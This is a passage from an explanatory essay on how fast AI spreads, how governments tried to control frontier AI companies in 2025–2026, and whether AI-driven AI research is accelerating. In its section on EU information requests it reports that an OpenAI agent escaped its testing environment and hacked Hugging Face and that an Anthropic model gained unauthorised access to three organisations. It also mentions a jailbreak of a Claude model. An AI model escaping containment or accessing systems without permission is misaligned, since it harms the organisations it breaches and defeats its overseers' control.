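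Early adopters probably matter most where they can take business from others. A law firm that uses AI to cut its prices puts pressure on its rivals, even if most lawyers would rather not change. Yotzov and colleagues find more AI use in younger and more productive firms, which is consistent with this, though such firms may simply like new technology.

The figures so far support Alexander on how people begin to use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor on how little most firms have reorganised. They don't show whether the remaining reorganisation will take decades, because a company that will redesign its work in 2028 could give the Census Bureau the same answers today as one that never will.

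### Public offices

There is less evidence about governments, and it is older. Alexander cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Formal adoption is growing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2025 that 11 agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 the year before. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. But a small pilot project and a system that handles millions of claims each count as one use.

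In a trial in late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. However, people are not very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own smaller trial and found no robust evidence that time savings had made staff more productive.

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can adopt AI too hastily or too slowly. New York City released a chatbot for business owners, apparently after too little testing, and it told them to break the law. Tax and welfare rules are so complicated that people already ask commercial chatbots about them, but governments offer few such services themselves. If officials wait too long, private companies will end up doing part of the state's work with less accountability. Citizens would then be bypassing public offices much as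 Alexander's colleagues bypass their hospitals.

Public offices have no competitors pushing them to change quickly, but Alexander points out that a single official with a chatbot can influence a decision that affects everyone. In April 2025, critics noticed that the formula behind new American tariffs resembled what several chatbots suggested when asked for one. The government denied using AI, and nobody has proved otherwise. If an official did get the formula from a chatbot, AI would have had a large influence on policy through just one conversation, without any office changing how it worked.

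### Misuse without adoption

Someone who wants to use AI to do harm does not have to reorganise anything first. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this limit to their argument in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but thought the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify extraordinary restrictions on AI companies. They replied that their case about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders and on how well society can prepare, and that it had never depended on slow diffusion.

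Nonproliferation and resilience are two contrasting policies for reducing harm from AI. Nonproliferation tries to limit who can get powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Resilience means making harm less likely and less severe, whoever has the AI. For example, email filters stop fraudulent messages regardless of who or what wrote them. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and software makers can pay people who report security flaws.

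Their first objection to nonproliferation is that it would not last. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. Governments would have to restrict more and more of what companies and researchers publish to keep the controls effective. Their second objection is that a policy that depends on a single barrier fails completely if someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. They also worry that licences would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one flaw could affect every product built on the same model.

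Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is computer security. Programs have long been better than unaided people at finding flaws in software, and anyone could download these programs. Defenders used them too, with better access to their own systems than attackers had, and became more secure. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was rough, with fifteen-year-olds able to bring down major websites. The American government tried to restrict encryption in the 1990s but later gave up, and encryption came to protect online banking and shopping.

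Resilience relies on the same slow organisations that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in the rest of their work. A hospital that needs years to adopt a diagnostic tool may also need years to replace vulnerable computers, while an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems at real risk. They concede that resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies to cooperate. They also acknowledge that the federal government is not known for doing this well and that its record on resilience so far has been underwhelming.

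That weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case for choosing resilience over restrictions, but not their case for investing in resilience. If open models are six months behind the best models and a hospital needs two years to secure its systems, restricting the best models would give the hospital six more months to prepare but would not protect it for the full two years. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for modest measures that could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities, such as voluntary testing before release.

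## Governments and frontier AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Restricting the best AI models gives hospitals time to prepare only if governments can restrict them. The continuity argument assumes they can, because states control territory, law and force. In 2026 the United States and the European Union both used legal powers against frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general models of their time. These episodes are evidence about whether a state can forbid something, understand it, and act in time. A government can have one of these abilities without the others. It might ban a model it does not understand, or understand a danger only after the damage is done.

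### Why states might lose control

In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), the political scientist Ian Bremmer revisits his 2021 claim that the world was becoming "technopolar", with a few technology companies sharing power that had belonged to states. His main example is Elon Musk's SpaceX, which kept Ukraine online with its Starlink satellites after Russia invaded in 2022. Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian ships, and Bremmer adds that even the Pentagon could not change his mind. But a supplier can refuse a customer without having the powers of a state, and in 2023 the Pentagon dealt with part of the problem by contracting with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine.

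By 2025 Bremmer thought that states and companies were merging more than competing. Governments had taken back some control, through American bans on chip exports and China's discipline of its own technology firms. Some of the Silicon Valley leaders who had hoped to escape the state were now trying to capture it, partly because AI cannot grow without state support. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Donald Trump return to office and then received sweeping authority over federal agencies. However, that authority depended on Trump's goodwill. Musk left the government within weeks of Bremmer's article, and when he and Trump quarrelled in public that June, Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies.

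The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial*: governments hesitate to control these companies because they rely on them for economic growth and national security. If she is right, weak regulation is poor evidence of a weak state, because the government may be able to regulate but unwilling to. Cases where a government wanted to overrule a company are better evidence of state power.

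Cheap weapons are a different kind of threat. In The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (2026), Sims argues that AI-guided drones are weakening the link between territory and power, because a large country can no longer protect its bases by putting them far from the border. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched drones from cargo trucks deep inside Russia and hit bombers as far away as Siberia. Twelve days later, Israel used drones launched from inside Iran to destroy radars and missile sites before an air attack. Sims expects governments in fragile regions to lose control to small armed groups, and warlords or companies to take over, much as the Hudson's Bay Company once governed large parts of North America. Sims expects strong states to survive by watching their citizens much more closely.

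This argument resembles Herz's claim that aircraft and missiles had pierced the state's hard shell, and it has a similar weakness. Russia and Iran lost equipment but kept governing the places the drones hit. Both attackers were states with large intelligence services, and Ukraine's president said his country's operation took a year and a half to prepare. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of what a small group could do. Sims is more persuasive about places like Yemen, though Yemen's government had lost the capital to the Houthi movement in 2014, long before AI drones were available.

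### The order to suspend Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable had the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Anthropic made Fable available to the public and Mythos to a smaller group.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. According to National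 Law Review, there is no known earlier case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order cited national security. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details and officials described the problem only orally. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It consisted mostly of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

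A senior administration official blamed Anthropic for the export controls, telling FOX Business that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns about the model and had lost the government's trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A suspected jailbreak was probably the immediate cause of the controls, but how dangerous it was remains unclear, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to play it down and the official had a political reason to blame the company.

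Two weeks later, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos again, according to DW. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress". On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to find and deal with security risks, and to help write standards for later models.

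In this case the state could clearly compel the company. Without going to court or needing a new law, it took a product away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening and obtained promises that Congress had never required. Two days earlier, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had reported on Dario Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing. Anthropic still supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It also said that applying the June standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier companies.

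The order also affected who decides whether other countries have access to AI models. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, raises the concern that AI companies could cut off weaker states during a dispute over taxes or content. European and Asian customers did lose access to a leading model in June, but the US government made that decision and the company objected.

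### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Defense Department sought to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. When negotiations failed in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March.

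Anthropic sued in two courts with different results. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the supply-chain-risk designation under another law. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would stop it from doing national-security work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said they were ruling on the company's conduct rather than its motives.

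The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but does not bar other federal agencies from using it. Anthropic asked the court in October to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

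The Pentagon could thus stop buying from Anthropic, but it had not made the company drop its two restrictions. In November Anthropic went public in what The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* calls the biggest initial share offering in history, so it could evidently afford to lose this customer. Excluding Anthropic also had drawbacks for the government. Segal notes that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran when the Pentagon made the designation. Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider and pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Mythos for its cybersecurity abilities.

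The US government paid for and owned the laboratories that built the atomic bomb, but it does not own the companies that build frontier models. A state that depends on private suppliers may find it easier to punish them than to make them deliver. Stronger measures also have legal limits. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them.

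### Chip exports and Nvidia

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the policy loosened. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent was to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. No chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

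Enforcement was also slow. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling. *The New York Times* reported that the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign firm's access to American technology, until 23 November 2026, four years after the controls began. A week earlier, it had issued a rule against another way around the controls, in which Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres.

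In an unusual case the same month, the government influenced a company's decision. Huang resigned on 12 November in a scandal involving a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The board said it did not intend to bring him back, but changed its mind within a week after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to reinstate him.

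These events fit Bradford's account and Bremmer's later one better than Bremmer's original claim. Nvidia persuaded the government to relax a rule, rather than defying the state or leaving its territory, and the president then persuaded Nvidia's board about who should run the company. The government kept the legal power to forbid exports throughout, and leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives want tighter chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. The state did badly at finding out where the chips went, and at using its power consistently when the company it was regulating was also a national asset.

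### What governments can find out

Segal also argues that the leading companies understand their technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough or a hidden weakness could take governments by surprise. He reports that private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on AI research outside defence was about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Spending is only a rough guide to the gap in understanding, because a regulator can test a model without building one, provided it has staff who know what to test and the company gives them access.

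The EU has tried to close the gap by demanding information. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the office asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. A company can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer, and if its answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

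In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. The requests followed incidents during the summer in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The companies had been deciding what to tell regulators, so the office used its new powers to request information they had not volunteered.

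Whether the Act covers these incidents is uncertain. Some lawyers say it applies only to models on the market, and these models were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but argues that they start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the courts disagree, the Act will not cover damage caused by models that get out during testing.

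If the Commission wins, its main sanction is a fine. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that fines for poor safeguards can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million. The EU can fine a company that wants European customers, much as France could put pressure on Yahoo, but it cannot send inspectors to stop a training run in a California laboratory.

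American states can regulate those laboratories more easily, and several have acted while Congress has not. *United States*, a summary by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists their laws. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, so outside specialists will do some of the checking that state officials are not equipped to do. These audits can establish whether a company followed the rules, but not whether the rules were good enough to prevent an accident. Auditing may also be harder by then, because newer models do more on their own and less of their reasoning is visible.

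Illinois can compel a company only as long as Congress allows it to, because federal law can override state law. Lawmakers have not agreed whether it should. According to Lau and colleagues, in November Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules.

### Laws and model releases

The AI Act partly supports Bremmer's view that rules for today's models would be out of date before governments could apply them. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, without rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations. The power to enforce them came more than five years after the proposal, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-4 and GPT-5.

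Other parts of the Act will take even longer. Its duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU was late because the technical standards that firms were supposed to follow were not ready, and defiance by companies had little to do with it.

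New York moved faster, but still more slowly than the companies. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about 18 months before the law takes effect. In the first 12 of those months, Anthropic alone released Claude Opus 4.1 (August), Opus 4.5 (November), Opus 4.6 (February) and Fable 5 (June).

This comparison can mislead, though, because a law still applies when companies release new models. California's duty to report critical incidents, for example, covers next year's models as well as last year's. A law becomes outdated when harm arises somewhere legislators did not expect. When EU legislators wrote the AI Act, they mostly expected harm from products on the market, but agents then caused harm while companies were still testing them.

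Governments also act much faster when they use powers they already have. The Commerce Department stopped Fable in an evening, and the Pentagon went from an announcement to a formal determination in four days. But the reasons they gave were much less clear than those a legislature would normally have to give. The former officials who supported Anthropic complained that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion first and found the justification afterwards. In both cases, the government was fast partly because it skipped the steps that would have shown whether it understood the problem.

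Congress had passed none of the main frontier AI bills by early December 2026. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's increasingly urgent warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington. Later that month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House that provides for, among other things, internal and external auditors to assess safety. The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot enforce it in court and the companies can withdraw. But the signers knew what had happened to Fable, and an informal promise may be more useful to a president who can also refuse export licences and cancel contracts.

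The politics changed in November, when Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, lists leading proposals that include federal safety standards, mandatory incident reporting, continuous independent evaluation, and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their systems after a breach. A September poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But the new Congress does not meet until January 2027, there is no consensus on which ideas to adopt, and Trump, who dislikes anything that could hold the industry back, can veto a bill.

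### Companies that ask for limits

Surprisingly, leaders of the frontier AI companies have themselves called for limits on AI development. On 30 November Amodei called for a law that would let the government halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. He called the delay substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

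A company might want a law as well as its own precautions because, if it slows down alone, its rivals will carry on, and it may lose its position without making the world much safer. The companies could try to agree among themselves, but competition law may forbid it, and nobody could punish a company that broke the agreement. A government can bind them all. By asking it to do so, Amodei and Altman are treating the state as the body that decides, which is hard to reconcile with Bremmer's 2021 claim.

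The companies also have selfish reasons. Small competitors may struggle to pay for audits and risk assessments, and the chip restrictions that Amodei supports would hold back Chinese rivals. Virkkunen has suggested that talk of extreme danger could be part of the companies' marketing. She added that companies should not put a system on the market if they consider it very dangerous.

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor. If a company takes 120 days to build each model with help from the previous one, a 90-day wait would stretch each round to 210 days, or 1.75 times as long. If AI later cut the building time to 20 days, each round would take 110 days, 5.5 times as long as it would without the wait. The rule would therefore slow companies most, proportionally, when AI progress was fastest. The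 slowdown would be smaller if companies could do useful work with older models while they waited. To enforce the rule, an inspector would need to know which model had done which work.

Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* say Dario Amodei's plan for a slowdown would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build such AI first.

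An American law would not bind Chinese companies, and neither government can compel the other. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, and the US government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The arrangement lets each government ask the other about an accident but does not require an answer, and unlike the Baruch Plan, it has no inspectors or penalties.

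## AI research done by AI

Amodei's proposed waiting period covers only one use of AI, building the next model. Institutions will probably slow that use less than any other. Unlike a hospital buying software, a frontier AI company already owns the tool, employs the people who know it best, and faces few rules about what it does with a model before release. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy is therefore weak evidence about what will happen inside these companies.

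### A company that uses AI to build AI

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain that uses each model to help build its successor. In early 2026, AI assistants make its algorithmic progress (the part that comes from better methods, not more computing power) 50 percent faster. By March 2027 the company has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed, and progress is four times as fast. By September its AI researchers are better than any human and think so quickly that a year passes for them every week, and progress is about 50 times as fast. The speedups would be far larger if the AI workforce never had to wait for experiments, a bottleneck the scenario takes into account.

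In their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue that the users who matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. They see no particular obstacle to the companies using their latest models immediately. They also think a company with AI far more capable than people could use it to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Writing in 2025, they expected the self-improvement loop to start within two to ten years.

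Such a loop could advance AI faster than outside institutions can respond, even if they worked at their usual speed. The European Union took five years to start enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. If AI had advanced at four times its old pace during that time, it would have made as much progress before enforcement began as it used to make in twenty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's role in AI research would probably grow gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement arrives. Alexander and his colleagues agree that there will be no jump, but argue that continuous change can still be fast, just as the face of Mount Everest is continuous but steep.

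### When a loop speeds up

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. A simple equation from the economics of growth is useful here:

dA/dt = A^φ × L^λ

A is the level of AI technology, for example how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, whether human or AI. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.8, doubling L makes progress 74 percent faster rather than 100 percent, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if later ones are harder because researchers have already found the easy ones.

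As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, L might grow in proportion to A, because a company with better AI has more and better researchers. Substituting A for L gives dA/dt = A^(φ+λ), and dividing by A gives a growth rate of A^(φ+λ−1). If φ + λ is 1, the growth rate stays constant. If φ + λ is more than 1, the growth rate rises with A, without limit. If φ + λ is less than 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, even though AI is doing all the research.

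Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If φ is 0.7 and λ is 0.8, their sum is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so the first three doublings take 12, 8.5 and 6 months. The first sixteenfold improvement takes 31 months, the second less than 8, and the third less than 2. The curve has no break, which is the point of the Everest comparison. If φ is −0.3 instead, the sum is 0.5 and the first three doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months.

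Taken literally, the first case reaches infinity after about 41 months, which is impossible. The equation leaves out the chips and electricity needed for experiments, which do not double whenever the software improves. Nobody has reliable values of φ and λ for frontier AI research. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, concluded in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that there is empirical evidence for rapid progress towards full automation, but that its effect on how fast AI capabilities improve is less well understood.

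### The work that stays slow

The usual objection to the loop is that AI research has bottlenecks, as software teams do. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole runs faster by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of it 50 times faster. That part now takes 1.6 days, but the other 20 days are unchanged, so the project takes 21.6 days and runs about 4.6 times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, the project would run only 5 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that the company had already run into it, because engineers were producing so much code with Claude that human review had become a new bottleneck.

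But the ceiling rises if AI takes over more of the work. If AI does 95 percent of it, still 50 times faster, the whole project runs 14.5 times faster, with a ceiling of 20 times. Amdahl's law therefore rules out a runaway loop only if there is some work AI can never do, or if research has to wait for something AI cannot supply.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI progress depends on experience of real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* presents their dispute with *AI 2027* as being about whether developers can build extremely capable AI in relative isolation, or have to release each version and learn from its mistakes. If they have to release it, every round of improvement must wait for customers to use the latest version. The essay also gives two possible answers to Narayanan and Kapoor. A model that became superhuman at programming, which is easy to practise in a laboratory, might acquire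 general skills that it could apply elsewhere. Large numbers of AI researchers could also watch training experiments closely and stop the unpromising ones early, which would free computing power for better ones.

Alexander and his colleagues add that how much real-world experience AI needs depends on how efficiently it learns. Self-driving cars took two decades, but a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so they see no reason to assume that AI will always learn as slowly as it does today. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move. But it does show that a learner can apply knowledge from one setting to another, which is the possibility in dispute.

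### What the companies report about themselves

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

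In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa on the forum LessWrong, participants considered what the growth in code implies. If programming used to take half of a researcher's time and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, then even instant coding could no more than double the amount of code produced. An eightfold rise means that coding and other work were not so tightly linked, or that much of the new code serves purposes that weren't worth the effort before. One participant suspected the latter, since faster coding lets a team test more product ideas but doesn't improve the ideas. Anthropic says that its staff now use Claude to build exploratory tools and fix problems they had long put off.

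Tests of research skill suggest that Claude is much better at pursuing a goal than at choosing one. Anthropic sets the goal and the checks in advance when it asks a new model to speed up the training code for a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

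Another trial left more to the AI. It studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Suppose the weak model scores 60 and the strong one would score 80 after training on correct answers. The result is measured as the share of that 20-point gap recovered under weak supervision. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap in a week, which would be about 5 points in this example. A group of Claude agents recovered 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

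Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a wrong direction, and had various models propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But where the researcher had made a strong choice, it favored the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The second result deserves more weight because progress depends a good deal on researchers' good choices.

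In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the company's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works without humans). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

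Anthropic calculated the Index by listing about 15,000 tasks from a month of work records and internal messages and sorting them into 542 categories, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and another copy of Claude rated how automated it was. In Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to judge AI's work carries risk and that there is no standard method. The Index also measures who does the work, not how fast the models improve. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and gain little speed if other work was causing the delays.

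OpenAI published its own figures that month in *Research acceleration* (2026). It said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an AI agent's running time) for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' work. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, partly because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

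Both companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, since fast progress attracts investors. They also have a reason to understate it, because a finding of dangerous acceleration could bring regulation or oblige them to slow down under their own policies.

### An outside assessment

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, checked some of this. From mid-August to late October 2026, it studied Anthropic's internal data, including unreleased models' scores, and interviewed about 15 of the company's staff. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It published its results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

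Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that this speedup did not come from faster growth in Anthropic's training compute.

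The various measures of acceleration at Anthropic differ a great deal:

| Measure | Factor | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, spring 2026 | 8 | 2024 | Company count |
| Output per person, March 2026 | 4 | Working without AI | Staff poll |
| Output per person, October 2026 | About 12 | Working without AI | Informal staff polls |
| Growth of benchmark scores, since October 2025 | 1.9 | Before October 2025 | METR's estimate from company data |

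METR treats the October polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. But a large gain for individuals and a modest one for the company can both be real. Under the bottleneck formula, the company would progress twice as fast if AI made staff 12 times faster at about 55 percent of what progress requires and did nothing for the rest.

METR attributes about 80 percent of the present acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On a simple reading, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI, instead of doubling. METR adds that its estimate could be too high, because the benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

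The estimate is also hard for anyone else to verify, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted many of METR's conclusions, however, and METR had no obvious interest in flattering the company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration.

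Part of the gap between public and private estimates comes from models that outsiders had never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gives an estimate of 1.7, which excludes the newest models. Anyone watching only released products, including a regulator, would have noticed the change later.

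The doubling does not show whether φ + λ exceeds 1. If researchers hand their routine work to AI assistants, the pace may rise once and then stay at its new level. A self-reinforcing loop would keep raising the pace with each new model, even with no extra staff or computing power. METR saw no strong signs of diminishing returns and foresaw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in its conclusion about bottlenecks, which it changed several times during the assessment.

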